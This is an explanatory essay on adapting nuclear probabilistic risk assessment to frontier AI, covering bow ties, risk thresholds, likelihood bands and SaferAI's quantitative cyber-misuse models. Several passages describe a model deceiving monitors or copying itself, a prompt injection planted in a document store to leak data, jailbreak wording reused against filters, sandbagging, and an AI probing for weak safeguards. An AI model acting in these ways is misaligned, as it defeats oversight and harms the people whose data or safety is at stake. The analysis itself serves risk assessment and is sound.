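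They excluded the remaining three methods for other reasons. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes, works best for routine tasks with good records, and they saw no routine task at AI companies that could lead to catastrophe if done badly. They excluded Monte Carlo simulation because they thought it neglects unlikely outcomes and because cross-impact analysis already uses it. Frequency-number diagrams, which plot how often accidents kill at least a given number of people, resemble risk matrices but cover only deaths.

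Some of these objections are weaker against a complete PSA. In the 1975 study, the trees covered human error as well as hardware, and they identified the rare accidents, so the Monte Carlo simulation did not have to. The objection about interaction is stronger, because neither kind of tree can represent a feedback loop. If one company's release makes its rivals hurry, and their hurry affects the first company's next release, a list of separate failures describes the process badly.

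System-theoretic process analysis is the technique on the list that differs most from PSA. It assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works. In one aviation example, the wheel-speed signals of a braking aircraft briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system operates, so two controllers act on the same false information. Koessler and Schuett suggest using the method to find out how a model in training could escape control, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it. The analysis lists unsafe actions and their causes but does not assign probabilities.

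### Bow ties and the case for numbers

Koessler and Schuett excluded fault trees and event trees but kept bow tie analysis, which combines them. A bow tie diagram has an undesired event in the middle, a simple fault tree of its causes on the left, and a simple event tree of its consequences on the right. Preventive controls are placed between the causes and the event, and reactive controls between the event and the consequences.

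One of their examples is a model that copies itself during training. It might do so because it has access to additional hardware or persuades someone to provide it. Preventive controls include cutting the system off from networks and requiring several people to approve access. If the model does copy itself, staff may not know whether they have found every copy, and the off switch may not stop the copies. Reactive controls include automatic detection of copies and an incident response plan.

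Koessler and Schuett valued bow ties because the diagrams focus on controls and are quick to draw. They acknowledged that bow ties also assume linear chains of events and ignore interactions, which was their main objection to trees. Because they still kept the technique, they seem to have found trees useful for organising safeguards but not enough to analyse the whole risk.

Koessler and Schuett preferred qualitative techniques because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is so hard to estimate. But they thought companies should at least attempt quantification, since numbers make concerns more concrete and easier to compare. They strongly recommended the Delphi technique for this, in which experts give forecasts independently, read one another's anonymized reasoning, and revise their answers. The evidence for its accuracy over long periods is slight. They found only one study, on the American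 mental health profession, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur over 30 years. This is weak evidence that the technique can forecast unprecedented catastrophes.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A company with a risk estimate also needs a limit to compare it with. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discussed such limits, taking the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where regulators set numerical limits on risk. For AI, a risk threshold might cap how many percentage points a system can add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold instead limits what a model can do, such as how well it can carry out a cyberattack.

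"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they refer directly to harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore advises companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds could play a more direct part if risk estimates became more reliable. The paper also argues that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

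The NRC's core damage limit stands in for its health goals, much as a capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold. The NRC could use its 1990 study to calculate how core damage related to those goals, but AI companies had no comparable study relating a model's score on a hacking test to economic damage. A company that derives a capability threshold from a risk threshold must still estimate that relationship, so it faces the uncertainty when it sets the capability threshold instead of when it applies it.

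### Why component failure rates do not transfer

In April 2025, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues published *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, the fullest adaptation of PSA to AI up to that time. They presented a framework and a spreadsheet workbook for applying it, but accepted that combining the failure rates of components, the central step of a reactor assessment, does not work for AI.

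Their main reason is that nobody, including researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks, can yet divide a network into parts with separate failure rates. An analyst can split a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, study how they connect, and combine their failure rates.

Developers retrain AI systems and release new versions, and an advanced system might alter itself, so a failure rate measured last year may not apply today. A system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such systems to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

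Testing only partly helps, because a test can show that a system has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. The harm also depends on how people and institutions react, and a small technical failure can grow as it spreads through them.

### How the framework traces a risk

In *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the characteristics of the AI system, which they call aspects. Reactor analysts often begin with an assumed initiating event instead, as the project's website notes. The aspects fall into four categories: capabilities, knowledge of particular subjects, affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act), and the areas of life where harm could occur.

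Assessors imagine each aspect in turn at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed. They consider harm from a system that performs a dangerous task well and harm from one that performs a useful task badly. They can also examine combinations, such as strong reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer network. This method samples hazards, and Wisakanto and colleagues do not expect it to find them all. It therefore does not meet the Lewis review's requirement that analysts show that whatever is missing adds little to the risk.

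For each hazard, assessors trace a pathway from the system to the harm. They can work forward, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. One of the paper's examples concerns an AI system that looks up information in a store of documents before it answers:

1. The system can add outside documents to its store.
2. An attacker prepares a document that contains hidden instructions.
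3. The system processes the document and stores it.
4. During a routine query, the system retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
5. It forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it.
6. The people whose data it has sent lose their privacy.

Assessors then estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiply the results. Wisakanto and colleagues describe this pathway without assigning levels to it, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the probability is 0.5 that an attacker plants such a document within a year, 0.3 that the system then follows it, and 0.1 that the resulting leak causes at least $10 million of damage. The product is 0.015, or about 1 in 67.

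### The bands and the report card

The assessor assigns the probability to one of nine likelihood levels rather than reporting it as 0.015. The highest level runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and each of the next seven covers a range ten times less likely than the one before, down to 1 in 100 million. The lowest level is for anything less likely than 1 in a trillion, so probabilities between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million have no level.

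Severity has six levels, defined by deaths, financial losses, lost jobs and other harms. A fixed table converts each combination of severity level and likelihood band into a risk level from 0 to 9. The rows below show the thresholds for deaths and the risk levels for three of the likelihood bands.

| Severity | Deaths, at least | Risk level at 1 in 10 or more | Risk level at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Risk level at 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
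|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Severe | 700 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The hypothetical data leak falls in the probability band from 0.01 to 0.1. Damage of $10 million puts it in the lowest severity level, so its risk level is 4. A filter that stopped nine out of ten such attacks would reduce the probability to 0.0015 and the risk level to 3.

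The workbook's report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects and for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that mild scenarios could not dilute a severe one. A reactor analyst would instead add up the frequencies of all accident sequences. A system with one level 5 scenario therefore gets the same overall score as a system with fifty, although a separate table counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity. Assessors also use the highest well-justified estimate when they still disagree after comparing their reasons.

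### Whether wide bands solve the problem

The bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use avoid false precision, as intended, and let assessors separate risks that differ by several orders of magnitude. That may be enough to decide where to add safeguards first. But assessors still have to judge which band is right without a known failure rate, and if nobody knows how a system will behave after its next update, their estimate could be wrong by several bands.

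The scale also sets the width of each band, regardless of how uncertain the evidence is. Suppose a pathway has three steps, and the evidence places the probability of each between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Their product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a range of three bands. Rasmussen's team carried such ranges through to the result. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately spare assessors that work, requiring a written account of the uncertainties instead and leaving formal error bars to future research.

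The conversion to risk levels loses more information. A 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths receives level 6, and so does a chance just under 1 in 1,000 of slightly fewer than 500 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 5 in the first case and almost 500,000 in the second. This is an extreme case at the edges of the bands, but it means a regulator could not use the risk level alone to check a numerical risk threshold.

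The bands therefore mostly show how hard the risks are to estimate. The accompanying written record is more useful, because it lets a reviewer see which assumption put a scenario in its band and challenge it. Wisakanto and colleagues defend the approach as "a mediocre answer to the right question", and concede that different assessors may not reproduce the same absolute risk levels. The project's page *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* adds that the workbook's ready-made examples may narrow what assessors imagine, and that progress in AI may quickly make an assessment obsolete.

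## Numerical AI risk models since late 2025, and whether three levels fit

In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published three linked papers on turning an AI system's test scores into estimates of annual damage. A company needs such estimates to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. SaferAI cites nuclear power as its precedent for moving from qualitative judgements to numbers.

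### Guarantees as well as probabilities

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the most general of the three papers, compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five fields combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which rule out certain failures no matter how unlikely an analyst thinks they are. For example, a reactor must cope with its design-basis accidents whatever its PSA shows.

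Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but developers cannot yet supply the deterministic half. They fit billions or trillions of numbers to data and have no blueprint from which to derive the system's behaviour. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe. Until such systems exist, AI developers have to rely on probabilistic models where reactor operators can also rely on design rules. This is a serious handicap, because absolute estimates of rare accidents have been the least reliable results of nuclear PSA.

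Some AI companies have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should inform safety cases, which are not meant to map every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. A safety case also needs very strong evidence for each claim it depends on. If there are ten independent claims, each 99% certain, the probability that all ten are true is about 90%.

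The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, already calls on signatories to model systemic risks. These include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Industry guidance is more qualitative. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to identify the most severe outcomes and to state what tools, skills and resources an attack would require.

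### From attack steps to expected damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, that bear on each factor.
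5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

For misuse, the calculation is:

Expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Analysts find the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the attack's steps, as along a single path through an event tree.

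Small changes at each step of an attack compound. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, an attack has four steps that each succeed half the time, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. The expected annual damage is 100 × 0.5⁴ × $1 million = $6.25 million. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 0.6, the damage rises to $12.96 million, so a 20% improvement at every step roughly doubles the total. Errors compound in the same way, so experts who overestimated each of ten steps by 20% would overestimate the damage about sixfold.

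Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. Such a network can represent common causes, such as an attacker's skill affecting several steps at once, but the team left out most of these links for simplicity. Its models also have no link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. If AI doubled the success rate and this in turn doubled the number of attackers, damage would quadruple.

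### Nine cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It took the attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another.

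The team kept two of more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report software flaws. Neither measures how well an AI system can deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on deception.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, in which groups of about ten criminals break into small businesses through flaws in public-facing web applications, steal data, encrypt files and demand ransoms averaging about $100,000. To estimate how many such groups exist without AI, the team started from roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger gangs. It assumed that about 200 of these were groups of about ten, that 40% of those groups attacked small businesses, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data,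 and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. This gives about 9 groups, which the team rounded to 10, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 1 to 40.

The number of attempts per group was harder to estimate because criminals do not report failed attempts. The team calculated 150 a year from staff time, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated. It settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Combined with the range for the number of groups, this gives a total of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year.

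The baseline probabilities for the main steps were 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for encrypting the files. Their product is 11%, and the team used an overall technical success rate of about 10%. About 30% of victims pay. Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 60 ransoms a year, or about $6 million, before the victims' recovery costs. This is only a rough guide to the scale, because the ranges are skewed in a way that makes the average higher than the product of the most likely values.

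Another weakness is that the figure of 350 attempts depends on an assumed success rate. The team took about 3.5 successful attacks per person per year from the records and divided by an assumed 10%. Had it assumed 5%, the same records would have implied 700 attempts. The records provide some evidence of how many attacks succeed, but much weaker evidence of the number of attempts or the success rate, and the method requires experts to estimate AI's effect on each of these two separately.

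### Nine experts and a language model

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, discussed the results with the others, and then estimated the factors again. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some thought AI would bring in few newcomers because the main obstacle is being accepted by a ransomware gang, such as LockBit, which had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new groups to work alone, using ransomware code that is already public.

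Because this process takes weeks or months, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios. The team prompted the model to answer as five specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. For comparison, the team also ran the model on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was larger than the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Any bias in the model would affect all eight scenarios, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

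In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage, and AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks increased it further. For espionage and for ransomware against large companies, expected damage was lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the language model's estimates were based on the reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other is that its ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. This second effect is unrelated to how attackers use AI. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

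The team's measure of "the best AI" is also doubtful. The method uses one task to mark the limit of a system's ability and assumes that the system can solve every easier task. On BountyBench, the best recorded agent had solved five of 47 tasks, which stood 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in a difficulty ranking made mainly by a language model. These ranks add up to 113 and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team set the limit at the 14th task. The agent had solved only two of the first 14 tasks. The leaderboard also lacked results for newer systems, so the team thought it had probably underestimated even the AI available at the time.

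There is little evidence that the estimates are right. In one test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that a good reviewer can catch planted errors, but not that the other nine values were correct. The team hopes to predict the results of controlled experiments in which people attempt attacks with and without AI, and to compare its models with security firms' records. Such records are hard to interpret because AI and attackers' behaviour change at the same time. Rasmussen's team could at least compare its predictions for two safety systems with operating experience.

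### Asking for the total instead

An expert could skip the steps and estimate directly how much damage a new AI system would cause in a year. The expert could then use everything known about the system instead of two benchmark scores, and could allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as businesses improving their defences as losses grow, or software developers using the same AI to find and fix flaws. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they disagree about the structure of the model, which the organisers chose for them.

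SaferAI replies that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. Two experts who both predict $5 billion of damage may have different attacks in mind, and a single total would hide this. But Murray and colleagues accept that when analysts split a scenario, they can miss routes that an expert's overall judgement would have covered. Experts may also imagine a different method of attack at each step, so that the product of their estimates corresponds to no attack that could really happen.

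In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, John Halstead and Luca Righetti used both approaches to study worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. They divided the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage, and also asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters for overall estimates. The respondents considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, meaning top-quality tools for breaking into computers. If that ability were widely available, their median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do $10 billion of damage during 2026 roughly tripled.

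The question about a $10 billion attack resembles a Level 3 result, which gives the frequency of harm above a certain size. SaferAI's main output is an average, which can be the same for very different risks. An expected loss of $10 million a year could mean 100 thefts of $100,000 each, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates such extremes and recommend modelling them separately. Past attacks offer little help in modelling them. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 study considers an attack on the American power grid that would black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. This is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

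Step-by-step estimates are probably more useful for choosing where to add safeguards. A direct estimate is a valuable check when comparing risk with a threshold, because errors in the steps compound. Both methods still require someone to choose the threshold. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from March 2026, notes that it is still unclear how large an increase in cybercrime should trigger action, and gives 10% as one possibility. The NRC settled the equivalent question for reactors in 1986 with its figure of 0.1%.

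### Three levels for misuse

Each of SaferAI's cyber models is a single chain from attacker to damage. The table below illustrates how such a chain could be divided into three levels. This mapping is not an established method.

| Level | Reactor | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The core is damaged | An attacker gets dangerous help from an AI system | An AI system starts to evade its developer's oversight |
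| 2 | Radioactivity escapes the containment | The attack gets past the victim's defences | The system gets past monitoring, isolation and shutdown |
| 3 | People and land suffer harm | The victim and others suffer losses | Society suffers harm |

If successful misuse is treated as core damage, a developer's filters are closer to emergency cooling than to containment, because they act before the misuse succeeds. The nearest thing to containment is the victim's own protection, such as backups and divisions within its network.

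In these terms, SaferAI's cyber models begin after Level 1. They assume that attackers already have unrestricted use of the AI system's abilities and that victims' defences stay fixed. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the results by the probability that an attacker gets this access, but they left this factor out because determined attackers could get around most safeguards at the time.

An analyst can define the intermediate state for misuse, although the boundary is somewhat arbitrary because AI can help an attacker a little or a lot. The definition must also include who received the help and what they plan to attack, since the same advice helps an experienced gang more than a beginner. SaferAI's scenarios already separate attackers by skill and targets by type, much as plant damage states separate accidents.

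One of the nine scenarios, in which brokers steal login details and sell them to other criminals, shows what happens when a state carries too little information. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the details in an attack. The team estimated this harm only roughly and suggests linking the broker model to a ransomware model in future, which would make the stolen details an intermediate state.

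Suppose brokers sell 1,000 sets of login details a year, 900 from small companies and 100 from large ones. Buyers use 2% of the small-company logins in attacks that cost $100,000 each, and 5% of the large-company logins in attacks that cost $5 million each. The expected damage is $1.8 million + $25 million = $26.8 million. If AI helps brokers reach larger companies, so that the split becomes 800 and 200, the damage rises to $51.6 million. In this invented example, a model that passed only the number of stolen logins to its next level would miss the near doubling, because that number stays at 1,000.

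A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed, because attackers adapt. If two filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests and fail independently, 1% of those requests get through, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse and share the wording that worked, and the filters' failures are no longer independent for anyone who has it. An attacker may also avoid the filters by modifying an AI model whose weights are public. Developers can get a better estimate by paying skilled people to attack the safeguards, but it will go out of date as attackers learn.

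### Three levels for loss of control

Loss of control is harder to fit into the method. In an earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the SaferAI team described such scenarios as unprecedented by definition. Uplift compares the risk with AI to the risk without it, and this ratio is undefined for loss of control because the risk without AI is zero. Murray and colleagues still expect their method to apply, because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

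The intermediate state is difficult to place. If it is "loss of control", meaning that nobody can stop the system, every safeguard has already failed and there is nothing left to estimate at Level 2. If it is an earlier point, such as the system's first attempt to evade oversight, Level 2 can still cover monitoring, isolation and shutdown. But developers may not notice such attempts, in which case they could not count how often they happen.

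The state would also have to record which tools and networks the system can use, whether it has copied itself, and what it knows about the safeguards. Unlike molten fuel in a containment building, a capable AI system might look for the weakest safeguard, and it could wait until one was switched off.

Tests may understate what an AI system can do, which Murray and colleagues identify as a common cause that would affect all their models. Testers may not try hard enough to bring out the system's abilities, or the system may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such an underestimate to outweigh every other input once a model includes it.

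An invented example shows why. Two safeguards stand between an AI system and escape. If tests have measured the system's abilities correctly, each safeguard fails once in 100 attempts, independently of the other. If the tests have understated them, each fails half the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests are wrong. Each safeguard then fails with an average probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, and an analyst who assumed independence would multiply 0.059 by itself to get about 0.35%. The correct figure is

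0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251, or about 2.5%.

This is seven times higher, and more than 99% of it comes from the case in which the tests were wrong.

Nuclear analysts record a shared cause, such as a loss of power, in the plant damage state. Operators can usually tell whether the power is on, but AI developers cannot look up whether their tests have missed an ability, so an analyst would have to calculate the risk in both cases and weight the results by probability. For now, the probability of a missed ability would come from expert judgement, and in this example changing it from 10% to 1% would cut the estimated risk almost tenfold.
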